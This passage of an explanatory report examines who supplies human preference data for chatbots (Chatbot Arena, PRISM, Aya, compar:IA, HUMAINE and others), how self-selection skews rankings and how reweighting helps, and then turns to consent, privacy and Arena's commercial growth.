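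Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because everyone in it responded. Meng could calculate it only after the election, when the results showed how people had voted. Preference data has no equivalent of election results, so measuring a project's bias requires finding out what some of the people who didn't take part would have said.

### What is known about Arena's voters

The published figures on Arena's voters describe what they typed much more fully than who they are. *Chatbot Arena* reports that by January 2024, about 77% of the site's conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. Singh and colleagues found that the share of English has since fallen.

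Users write their own prompts because the site's designers chose not to suggest any. The average prompt was about 95 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 37 in OpenAssistant and 19 in Anthropic's comparisons. Some users were probably pasting in code or documents. Conversations averaged only 1.3 turns, so most votes concern the first answer to a question, and few concern a long exchange.

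The site received one or two thousand votes a day, with spikes when it added new models or updated the leaderboard. People who follow AI news are the most likely to visit on those days, so they probably cast disproportionately many of the votes, though nobody surveyed voters to confirm this.

The voting procedure includes no questions about age, sex, country, occupation or experience with AI. The language of a prompt is a poor substitute, because a programmer in Amsterdam may well write to a chatbot in English. A login can link votes from the same account but does not show the account holder's age or occupation.

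Arena weights its votes only to correct for how often it shows each pair of models. If older people prefer model B and rarely visit the site, this weighting leaves model B's score too low. If the population likes two models equally but self-selection gives one of them 53% of the votes, that model will lead by about 21 points on Arena's scale, nearly as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over the runner-up in the July 2025 votes. The confidence intervals around the scores account only for chance, so they don't include the error from self-selection.

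Ziems and colleagues note that annotators' social positions affect the values a model learns. A developer can at least ask paid annotators about those positions, but a developer who trains a reward model on Arena's votes has no way to check which groups the model has learned from.

### Limiting and reweighting contributions

A project can stop its busiest contributors from dominating by capping the number of comparisons it counts from each person, or by giving every person the same total weight. Suppose 100 volunteers compare answers written as lists with answers written as paragraphs. Five volunteers make 200 comparisons each, and four of them always choose lists. The other 95 make ten each, and 38 of them always choose lists. Everyone else always chooses paragraphs.

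| Rule | Share of the vote for lists |
|---|---|
| Count every comparison | 61% |
| Count at most 20 comparisons per person | 44% |
| Give each person equal weight | 42% |

Most volunteers prefer paragraphs, but lists win if the project counts every comparison equally. The cap fixes this but discards 900 of the 1,950 comparisons. Giving each volunteer equal weight keeps them all, but someone who made ten careless clicks then has as much influence as someone who made 200 careful judgments. This could make the results worse on difficult questions if the people who stay longest are also those who know the subject. Both rules also depend on recognizing each person, so someone with several accounts can get around them.

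Neither rule changes who joined in the first place. For that, statisticians use post-stratification, which divides contributors into groups and reweights each group to match its share of the population:

weight = share of the population / share of the sample

Suppose OpenAssistant's volunteers were 89.1% men and 10.9% women, and the target population is half men and half women. Each man gets a weight of 0.5/0.891, or about 0.56, and each woman a weight of 0.5/0.109, or about 4.6. If 70% of the men and 40% of the women prefer answer A, weighting lowers the overall share who prefer A from 67% to 55%.

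The weighted figure is right only if the men and women in the project have the same preferences as men and women in general. Suppose people who join AI projects are unusually fond of answer A, and in the whole population only 60% of men and 20% of women prefer it. The true figure is 40%. Weighting has removed 12 of the 27 points of error, but the estimate still wrongly shows a majority preferring A.

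Weighting also has a statistical cost, because a few people count for a great deal. With these weights, 270 volunteers provide only about as much information as 105 with equal weights. Meng extends his formula to cover this:

error = ρ_w × √((1 − f + CV²)/f) × σ

CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average, and ρ_w is the correlation that remains after weighting. In the OpenAssistant example, CV is about 1.25, which makes the middle term about 60% larger when only a small share of the population responds. Weighting then reduces the error only if it cuts the correlation by more than about 38%. Meng finds that weighting often helps but rarely comes near the accuracy of a random sample.

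In practice, nobody can reweight OpenAssistant's published rankings by age or sex. The volunteers gave this information on a separate form, and the project merged their rankings before releasing them. A project that wants to allow reweighting has to store each judgment with the contributor's characteristics, which means asking for personal details that some people won't want to give.

### The Moral Machine

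The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gathered one of the largest collections of volunteers' comparisons before chatbots. Each visitor saw two outcomes of an unavoidable crash involving a self-driving car and chose the more acceptable one. For example, the car might stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians, or swerve and kill its three passengers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

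The researchers had not planned for such a large audience. Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they launched the Moral Machine site on 23 June 2016 as a companion to a paper, and that it crashed 30 minutes later. People also posted reaction videos, filming themselves as they responded to the site. These videos presumably brought in mostly visitors who watch that kind of video.

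Each session had 13 dilemmas. The program generated them at random, within limits that ensured two tests of each of six preferences, such as sparing the young or sparing more lives. It also randomized which outcome appeared on the left. People could leave mid-session or play as many sessions as they liked, and they averaged about 17 decisions each.

This random design let the researchers separate, for example, the effect of a character's age from the effect of the number of lives at stake. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, with a standard error of 0.08 points. Awad and colleagues left the confidence intervals off their chart because they were too narrow to matter.

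Awad and colleagues randomized the dilemmas but not the people who answered them. The statistical framework they adopted starts from a random sample of a population, but their respondents were whoever visited the site. The site was at first available only in English, and nine other languages were added later. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents had between 101 and 448,125 each. One country supplied nearly a fifth of all respondents, while about 100 countries and territories had too few to analyze separately. The tiny standard error of the worldwide result doesn't account for how unevenly the respondents were drawn.

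Four months after the launch, Awad and colleagues added an optional survey on age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. About 21% of respondents, or 492,921 people, filled it in. The researchers used the answers to test whether the results depended on who had taken part. None of the six characteristics changed any preference by more than 0.1, on a scale where the preference for sparing the young was 0.49. They also split the respondents into two groups by each characteristic, and both groups always leaned the same way. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, though the preference was stronger among women.

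This test is sensible because if the result has the same direction in both halves, reweighting them cannot reverse it. A project that collects preference data could run the same test on its most important findings before working out exact weights.

The test considers one characteristic at a time, though, so it could miss a combined group, such as older religious women, with the opposite preference. Survey respondents also selected themselves twice, first by visiting the site and then by answering optional questions. People who visited during the first four months and never returned had no chance to answer. The test also measures only the direction of a preference, while a policymaker may also need to know its strength.

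People's preferences varied more with where they lived than with their age or sex. The researchers found three clusters of countries with substantially different preferences. One contained North America and much of Europe, and another included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The strength of a worldwide preference therefore depends on how many people from each cluster happened to visit. Reweighting by population would help but would put great weight on very few people. If a country with 101 respondents has ten million inhabitants, each respondent represents about 99,000 people, and chance alone could easily move the country's result by five percentage points or more.

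Some errors would remain even in a perfect sample. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, challenged the finding that people want cars to value some lives more than others. After several studies with a different question format, they concluded that the apparent preference came from the Moral Machine's format, which makes people choose whom to kill in every dilemma. Comparisons between AI answers also make people choose between two options, though sites such as Arena let them reject both.

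### Missing groups and unrecorded traits

Post-stratification doesn't work for a group with no members in the sample, because the formula would divide by zero. Analysts usually merge such a group with a similar one. If a project has no contributors over 80, for example, those aged 65 to 80 can stand in for the older group. This assumes that the two groups agree, which the data can't test.

A group with hardly any contributors is almost as difficult. OpenAssistant's complete trees contain a single message in Bengali, a language with more than 200 million speakers. Weighting the dataset by number of speakers would multiply that one message enormously, and its author's habits would represent the preferences of all Bengali speakers. Analysts often trim extreme weights to avoid this, but trimming brings back part of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

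Unrecorded traits can bias the data even when it looks balanced after weighting. A project's volunteers might match the population on age, sex and country and still all be people who like chatbots enough to judge them in their spare time. If such people are more tolerant of long answers, or more willing to trust a confident tone, the weights won't correct for it. Willingness to take part may be the trait that matters most, and weighting can't adjust for it because everyone in the dataset shares it.

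Analysts can reweight Arena's data only by what people asked. For example, they could raise the share of Chinese prompts from 5% of the total to about 15%. The new ranking would show how models compare when Arena's users write more often in Chinese, but not what Chinese speakers in general prefer, because the prompts would still come only from people who found the site and chose to vote.

To detect skew that the weights miss, a project could put some of its comparisons to a few hundred randomly chosen people and see how far their answers differ from the volunteers'. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality datasets far more weight than their size suggests when combining them with large ones. In the poem example, a random sample of 500 people would deserve more weight than the 100,000 votes. However, the project would have to find those 500 people and persuade the ones who don't care about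 AI to answer.

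## Recruiting participants by country and demographic group

Paying participants can bring in people who don't care about AI. A project that pays can also choose whom to invite, and so fill some of the gaps that an open website leaves. The PRISM team did both in late 2023. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, reports that 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38, took part in a study of 21 language models. They earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so a typical participant received about £10.50.

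Payment changes who volunteers for a study, but it doesn't end self-selection. Someone who would never vote on Arena for fun may rate answers for £10.50. But PRISM recruited all its participants through the recruitment site Prolific, so people with no interest in online piecework are still missing.

### How PRISM chose its participants

Kirk and colleagues recruited samples in the UK and the US that matched simplified census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific could supply such samples only for these two countries, and each sample needed at least 300 people, which skews the whole dataset toward two countries already over-represented in AI research. The researchers later found that the samples differed somewhat from recent census data, and they partly corrected for the difference.

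Outside these two countries, most of Prolific's workers live in Europe or North America, so a single open study would have filled up with them. Kirk and colleagues set up 33 separate studies, one for each country with at least two eligible workers. They used quotas to give each region of the world a similar number of places, and balanced men and women where they could.

Quotas can't make a few participants representative of their country. Every participant had to speak English, and the sample still skews White, Western and educated. In countries where English is a second language, people who can chat with an AI model in English have probably had more schooling than others there. Prolific's pool is also limited to 45 countries, according to the company's *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations*.

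### A survey and six conversations

PRISM's participants first filled in a survey that asked about their age, religion, education and familiarity with language models. Of them, 28% were very familiar with the models, 61% somewhat familiar and 10% not familiar at all. Researchers can therefore use PRISM's data, unlike Arena's votes, to check whether people who know language models well prefer different answers from newcomers.

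The survey also asked how important various qualities are in an AI model. Most people agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness are important, and the average scores for these qualities were between 86 and 89 out of 100. The average for alignment with the participant's own values was only 54, and opinions varied widely. So people disagree about whether an assistant should share their values, as well as about the values themselves.

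Each participant then held about six conversations, which went as follows.

1. The participant chooses a type of conversation: about anything, about something that reflects their values, or about something controversial in their community. They hold two of each.
2. They write an opening message, and up to four models answer it.
3. They rate each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software records a score from 1 to 100 but doesn't display it, so that people won't try to match their earlier scores.
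4. The model with the highest score continues the conversation. From then on, it gives two answers to each message, and the participant rates both.
5. At the end, the participant rates the chosen model on qualities such as creativity and safety, explains what mattered in the choice, and describes in writing what an ideal conversation would have been like.

Unlike OpenAssistant's organizers, Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to hold a total of 8,011 conversations.

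The slider records how much better a person thinks one answer is than another, which a vote does not. If someone gives four answers 90, 85, 30 and 20, researchers can turn the scores into six comparisons and also see that the person found the first two answers almost equally good. But one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 85. Comparisons avoid this problem because they use only the order of each person's scores.

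### Who raises which topics

In the first of three case studies, Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening messages by meaning. About 70% fell into 22 topics, from recipes to the Israel–Palestine conflict. The researchers then estimated how a participant's gender, age, ethnicity, religion and birth region affected the chance of raising each topic, controlling for the type of conversation.

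About 11% of these effects were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance alone. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

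A skewed group of contributors therefore affects both which questions a dataset contains and which answers are preferred. Still, most traits had no detectable effect on most topics, and people from very different backgrounds often asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants sent near-identical messages asking whether God exists. Such overlaps are valuable because differences in the ratings can't come from differences in the question.

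### Rankings that change with the raters

For the second case study, Kirk and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons and ranked the models with a method inspired by PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. A model's score is the share of time a person would spend at it if they kept moving between models and were more likely to move to a model that often beats the current one. With only two models, if A beats B in 64% of comparisons, the person would spend 64% of the time at A.

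The models' ranking depended on where the raters came from and what the conversation was about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked second overall but four places lower among people in the US. One of Meta's Llama models fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B, a small French model, rose seven in Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where participants could talk about anything, while the reverse was true of Anthropic's Claude 2.

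Some of the regional differences may be due to chance. The analysis used 6,669 conversations with 1,246 people, and each region supplied only a fraction of them. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 participants, the results were so noisy that the top ten models were hard to tell apart.

PRISM's ranking also differed from Chatbot Arena's. When Kirk and colleagues applied their method to votes from both, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr did significantly better. A model from Cohere came first in PRISM, GPT-4 Turbo fifth and GPT-4 ninth.

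PRISM and Arena differed in more than who took part, so their results don't by themselves show that a broader public has different tastes from Arena's enthusiasts. PRISM's participants mostly talked about values and controversies, while many of Arena's users ask about programming. PRISM's models were also told to answer in 50 words or fewer, so that length would not sway people and reading would not tire them. This limit gave models that are good at detailed explanations or long programs little chance to show it.

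Refusals explain part of the result. Participants gave lower scores to answers containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and even lower scores to outright refusals. They preferred longer answers and those that ended with a question. But together, the features Kirk and colleagues examined explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Researchers would have to show the same answers to Arena's voters and PRISM's participants to find out how much the raters matter.

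### Choosing a model for everyone

The third case study tested what happens when a small group chooses a model for everybody. Kirk and colleagues drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a census-matched sample and treated the model with the highest average rating in this group as its choice. They repeated the draw many times, checking how the whole sample had rated each group's choice. They also tried groups of 100 men, 100 White people, or 100 people aged 45 or over.

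Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the whole sample liked less. Groups drawn from only one part of the population also tended to choose models that everyone else liked less. In the US, for example, groups of men chose models that the whole sample liked less than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size.

Groups of White Americans were an exception. They made slightly better choices for the population as a whole than mixed groups did, but worse choices for people who weren't White. White people were the largest ethnic group in the sample, so 100 of them may have given a more precise estimate of what most people liked. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would prefer the all-White group and miss the worse results for people who weren't White.

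When the most popular model in the US sample was one of the four on offer, participants rated it highest only 45% of the time, though random choice would give 25%. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone.

People rated answers to particular questions, so the same person could prefer one model's recipe and another model's answer about immigration. The 45% therefore does not mean that 55% of Americans have a different favorite model. The figure combines disagreement between people with ordinary variation in how well each model answers. It also describes models from 2023, which newer ones have since replaced.

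### Answers too alike to reveal disagreement

PRISM's team put most of its effort into recruiting varied participants. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that varied recruitment achieves little if the answers participants choose between are all alike. Suppose someone tells an assistant, "I'm struggling with a loss," and half of the participants would like an answer that draws on their faith, while the other half would like a secular one. If both answers on offer are secular and one is warmer, nearly everyone may pick the warmer one. The dataset would then show broad agreement about warmth without recording the disagreement about faith, even if the participants matched the census perfectly.

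Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared people's preferences with what models write. The polling company YouGov recruited about 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each country's sample matched its population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, in a local language and chose the best of four answers to each.

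Three of the four answers expressed different values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. Most prompts measured participants on one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, such as religious belief, to secular-rational ones, such as reason and social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. Choosing the answer at one end of a scale counted as 0, the other end as 1, and the balanced answer as 0.5. Each person's score was the average of their choices.

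People's values varied widely within every country. Most people scored near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each combination of values. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models in English, almost every answer leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. The models' range covered only 41% of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values.

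The 41% figure depends on how the researchers counted. Their main analysis leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, so it ignores cases in which people were happy with what a model would normally write. But they counted a person as covered if their score was above the lowest model scores on both scales, which favors the models. A language model sorted the answers by values, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time. The percentage is therefore rough, but the models' lean in one direction is hard to dismiss.

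### Asking for different answers

Developers usually get several answers by running a model several times with some randomness. This changes the wording more than the values. Across the models, a set of four answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. If each answer independently had a 4% chance of being traditional, four answers would include at least one about 15% of the time:

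1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15

Reaching 60% in this way would take 23 answers, far more than most people would read.

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues have the model write all four answers at once, with an instruction that they should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one traditional answer in the set makes another less likely. The method raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

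They then tested whether the method makes preferences easier to learn. They built three datasets from PRISM's opening messages. The first had answers from one model run repeatedly, the second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had one model's deliberately varied answers. In each dataset, a language model picked the answer closer to a chosen value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained Llama models on these choices.

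After training on either of the first two datasets, the models expressed the chosen value barely more than before. After training on the varied answers, they beat their original versions on this measure about 70% to 90% of the time. Varied answers from one model worked much better than ordinary answers from 21 models. Because the machine judge both labeled the data and scored the results, the experiment shows that a set of similar answers can fail to capture a preference, but it doesn't show what PRISM's participants would have chosen.

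The remedy also depends on which values the model treats as diverse. People still can't choose their own view if it is missing from all four answers, and about 40% of the varied sets contained no traditional answer.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. They recruited 3,603 paid annotators through a data-labeling platform. The annotators were in the same five countries as the YouGov survey respondents but were a separate group. In the opening turn, they chose among four answers, three deliberately varied and one ordinary.

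| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where they live | 38 countries | 5 countries |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28 to $90, by country and education |
| Messages with rated or compared answers | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

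A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but the full set does not match any population. With ten or more people judging the same prompt, researchers can see directly how their opinions differ. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so researchers can compare their views only where several people happened to ask the same thing.

### Aya's volunteers

Prolific and YouGov can recruit only where they have members. Cohere's Aya project recruited volunteers instead. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus et al., 2024) reports 2,997 registered contributors in 119 countries, three times the number of countries where PRISM's participants lived.

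At first, contributors could log in only with Discord, the chat service where OpenAssistant's volunteers met. People in some countries couldn't use Discord or rarely did, so the team added Google login. It also made the site work on phones, which 46% of users relied on. Speakers of Wolof, a West African language that the organizers had not planned for, contributed enough for it to be included in the dataset.

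Aya's contributors seem to have been more varied than OpenAssistant's, but they were still far from representative of the world's population. About 68% were men, compared with 89% of respondents to OpenAssistant's survey, and more than two thirds of Aya's contributors were between 18 and 35. Asian languages received 59% of the contributions and African languages 27%. Malagasy had the most examples of any language, at 14,597, while Kurdish had 79.

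Spreading 3,000 people over 65 languages also left few for each. Half of the languages had 15 contributors or fewer. In 12 languages, the five most active people supplied all the entries, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single volunteer supplied them all. One contributor, with 3,684 entries in three languages, misunderstood the task and submitted pieces of text with their continuations instead of questions with answers.

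Halfway through the project, the organizers added a quality score, based on other volunteers' ratings, to the leaderboard. Answers then became markedly longer. The guidelines encouraged expanding short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and volunteers tended to approve of longer entries. As on OpenAssistant, the scoring probably influenced how people wrote.

### France's public comparison site

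Compar:IA, which the French culture ministry runs with the government's digital agency, reaches people through schools, universities and public workshops. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the platform collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French, compared with 1.5% of the conversations in an earlier public collection from Arena. Users compare two anonymous answers, as on Arena, and then see an estimate of the energy used to produce each one.

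Anyone can use the site without an account. This protects privacy and makes it easy for beginners to join, but the operators don't know their voters' age, education or occupation, so they can't weight the votes to match the French population. Termignon and colleagues say that their users are more interested in AI and digital tools than most people, and that outreach through schools and public institutions reinforces this.

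They also describe participation as entirely voluntary, with no pay, points or badges. Free access to 104 models is still a reward, and some users may have had little choice. Pix, a French online platform for digital skills, has made the site part of its AI course, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. Requiring students to compare chatbots in class brings in people who would never have visited Arena, but it could also fill the data with teenagers' questions and tastes.

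French voters respond to layout, as Arena's voters do. *What Wins a Vote?* analyzes 137,113 French votes and finds that answers with more bold text, headings and lists won more often. Adjusting for formatting moved three models by Mistral, a French company, from second, third and ninth place to 15th, 24th and 33rd. Layout may therefore explain much of their original ranks, which readers could easily credit to Mistral's command of French. But comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no sign that the adjusted ranking measures ability better than the original.

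Termignon and colleagues plan versions in other European languages, starting with Danish, and hope to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each. A national site can fill gaps in language coverage that PRISM could not. But without information about its voters, researchers can't tell which French or Danish speakers' preferences it has recorded.

### Leaderboards that record who votes

In September 2025, Scale AI, which supplied some of InstructGPT's contractors, launched SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard that breaks down votes by group. Its voters are registered with Outlier, Scale's platform for contributors. They get free use of leading models and can skip any comparison. A Scale product manager told Bloomberg that taking part is "voluntary and unpaid" (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

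Scale AI did not choose the voters in SEAL Showdown to match any population. Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, calls the rankings representative because the voters come from more than 100 countries and Scale verifies their age, education and profession. But Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives a median age of 31 and states that 88.6% of users have a college degree.

Gu reports that Google's Gemini joined ChatGPT and Claude in first place in Africa and Oceania, and among users over 50, but Gemini could have tied for first there just because there were fewer votes. A model's rank on Showdown is one plus the number of models that are clearly ahead of it, after allowing for chance. Smaller groups have wider margins of error, so fewer models are clearly ahead and more share first place. Africa and Oceania supply only 8.6% and 2.1% of users, the smallest shares of any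 continent, and people aged 55 and over make up 7.4%. This explanation assumes that Scale used the same ranking rule for each group.

HUMAINE, a leaderboard by Prolific, recruits separately for each demographic group. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe how 23,404 people in the UK and US compared 28 models for £9 an hour. Prolific filled 22 groups of similar size: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three groups by political affiliation in the US and five by party in the UK. Participants chose a subject, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and judged which was better overall and on four specific qualities.

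HUMAINE's statistical model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for ties:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number ν sets how common ties are, and η is A's advantage over B for a particular participant. This advantage combines the general difference between the models with adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. To rank the models for the whole population, Petrova and colleagues weight the adjustments by each group's share in the census.

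Participants called a tie 10% of the time when they judged which model was better overall, but 65% of the time when they judged trust, ethics and safety. If two models are equally good, η is zero and the chance of a tie is ν/(2 + ν), so these rates correspond to values of ν of about 0.22 and 3.7. Most conversations were requests for information, which seldom give a model a chance to behave unethically, and even a representative sample of participants reveals little about safety if their conversations don't test it.

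Age divided participants most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, another Mistral model, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second among younger people and tenth among older people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older people. According to Prolific's *Product Updates*, age remained the largest source of disagreement after newer models joined the leaderboard.

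This is a serious problem for sites whose voters are mostly young, but it doesn't show that older people have different tastes in answers. Participants chose their own subjects, and PRISM's older participants talked more about elections and travel. Older people on HUMAINE may have preferred Gemini because it was better at the things they asked about. Researchers could test this by giving every age group the same prompts. HUMAINE's three authors all work for Prolific, which makes money by recruiting participants and so gains if developers believe demographic samples matter.

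HUMAINE adds its adjustments together, so its formula would not capture a preference shared only by older Black voters, for example. Detecting one would take many more votes from each combined group, and even single groups have few votes per pair of models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reuses HUMAINE's data, which by then held 174,000 votes. Narrowed to 15 models, the data includes 14,266 votes from the largest ethnic group listed and 1,392 from the smallest. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so the smallest group has an average of about 13 votes per pair.

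## Consent, ownership and who profits

Projects differ in what rights people keep when they supply preference data and in who profits from their work. PRISM's participants knew they were taking part in a study, but many of Arena's users just want help with a letter or a program, and a company receives the record of their choice and earns money from it.

### What contributors agree to

OpenAssistant's volunteers gave informed consent to contribute to a dataset that the organizers planned to publish. The dataset's Apache 2.0 license lets anyone copy, change and sell the data, provided they keep the license and its notices.

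PRISM had approval from a research ethics committee at Oxford and consent from each participant. It released what participants wrote under a Creative Commons license that allows any use with credit, but it limited the models' answers to noncommercial use. A company can therefore use the prompts in a product but can't freely use the full comparisons, which include the models' answers.

Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, revised in February 2026, people accept the terms just by browsing the site. They own their prompts and the answers they receive, but they may not sell the answers. They also give Arena a permanent, irrevocable license to copy, change, publish and earn money from both, and to pass these rights on to others. Arena owes them nothing in return.

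| | OpenAssistant | PRISM | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people consent | Informed consent to building a public dataset | Informed consent to a study that an ethics committee approved | Using the site counts as accepting its terms |
| What they receive | No money | £9 an hour | No money; free use of the models |
| Who can use the data | Anyone, for any purpose | Anyone, but the models' answers only noncommercially | Arena and whomever it chooses; the public gets a small part |
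| Whether they can revoke the license | No | No | No |

Contributors can't take back the license in any of the three projects, but the projects differ importantly in who holds it. OpenAssistant gave everyone, including its volunteers, the same rights, while Arena's users give them to one company, which decides who else gets the data. Arena can also change its terms at any time, but nobody can withdraw OpenAssistant's Apache license from people who already have the dataset.

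### When a comparison contains a real conversation

A preference record contains the user's prompt and both answers as well as the vote. Suppose a woman asks Arena to help her tell her manager that she needs time off for cancer treatment, and she mentions her job, her town and the hospital. Both answers repeat some of these details, and her vote shows whether she preferred to name the illness or keep it vague. Even with her email address removed, a colleague who read the record might recognize her. She may also have described her manager, who never agreed to share any information.

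Such conversations are valuable because they are real. OpenAssistant's volunteers knew that strangers would read the dataset they were writing for, so they had a reason to leave out private matters. But an Arena user who asks for help with a letter may get a less useful one if they leave out private details. Arena's terms forbid users to enter personal information, including medical and financial details, but people often need help with these subjects.

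*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to what people type into chatbots than to the data developers scrape from the internet. For preference data, the risk depends largely on who can see the conversations. Arena's *Privacy Policy*, in effect since December 2025, counts votes and prompts as user content, along with details such as whether someone copied an answer. Arena may share this content and "other personal information" with the developers of the models on the site, who may use it to improve their products. Arena may also publish data that includes personal information.

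Arena makes a stronger promise in its FAQ, where it tells users that it de-identifies any data it shares publicly or with a developer, so that nobody can link the data to them. The company may well do this, but its privacy policy allows it to do less. Free text is also difficult to de-identify. A program can easily find phone numbers, but it may miss a description that fits only one person, such as a head teacher in a small town who is being treated for cancer.

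People in Europe and some US states have a limited right to ask Arena to delete their personal information. Arena warns that it may not honor requests from people without an account because it may be unable to verify their identity. Even if Arena deletes the information, copies may remain elsewhere, because Arena does not necessarily control what developers do with the data they receive, and anyone can keep a copy of a published dataset. If a developer has already trained a model on a conversation, deleting the record won't remove what the model learned from it.

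The other projects have privacy risks too. Each published OpenAssistant message includes a code for its author, so anyone who works out who wrote one message can find that person's others. PRISM's records link conversations about values and controversies to survey answers about age, religion and education. Researchers need this information to check whether groups differ, but it could make participants easier to recognize if few others come from their country.

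### From university project to company

LMArena wrote that when it launched its first leaderboard, "we weren't trying to build a company". The company incorporated in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Its founders are Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who were postdoctoral researchers at Berkeley, and Ion Stoica, a professor there.

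| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The company incorporates |
| May 2025 | It announces $100 million in seed funding |
| September 2025 | It starts selling evaluations |
| December 2025 | Annualized revenue passes $30 million |
| January 2026 | It raises $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | Annualized revenue reaches $100 million |
| October 2026 | It reportedly raises $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion |

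LMArena announced the seed round, and it confirmed the January round, the valuation and the December revenue in a press release (LMArena, 2026). The October figures are less certain. They come from HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), a short report on an investment news site. Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena's customers pay for what they use, so the company can't count on the same income next year.

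The University of California's investment arm co-led both the seed round and the January round. If Arena's shares rise in value, some of the gain will go to the public university where the project started. None of the announcements mentions a share for voters.

About 96% of the votes Arena had collected by June 2026 came after the company incorporated, so it is mostly inaccurate to say that Arena took votes people had given to a university and sold them. The early voters contributed more to its reputation than to its current data. Later voters could have known that they were using a company's product, although Angelopoulos said that month that many people still saw Arena as "like an open-source project".

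### What Arena's customers buy

AI companies pay Arena to find out how people judge their models. LMArena names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. The paid service measures how a model performs for users in fields such as law, medicine and software engineering. A developer might learn that its model does well with programmers but loses to a rival on legal questions, and work on its legal answers next.

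*$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, by the investment research firm Sacra, compares Arena to Nielsen, the television ratings company, because Arena sells users' combined preferences back to the companies that make the models. Sacra says a customer's bill rises with the number of comparisons, votes and prompts it uses, so Arena earns more as user activity grows.

Customers pay for the work of Arena's staff as well as for votes. The staff run the site, filter the votes and do the statistics, and the raw clicks would be worth much less without this work. But the staff would have little to analyze if people stopped voting. Even AutoEval's estimates depend on earlier votes. When Arena raised its seed money, an investor at Lightspeed Venture Partners called its record of how models perform "one of the most valuable data assets in AI", as LMArena reported.

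Arena states that it doesn't sell personal information, as defined by US state privacy laws. This is compatible with its business, because a report that lawyers preferred one model to another need not identify the lawyers. Privacy laws protect people from exposure, but they don't settle whether people should get a share of the revenue from their judgments.

### The charge of free labor

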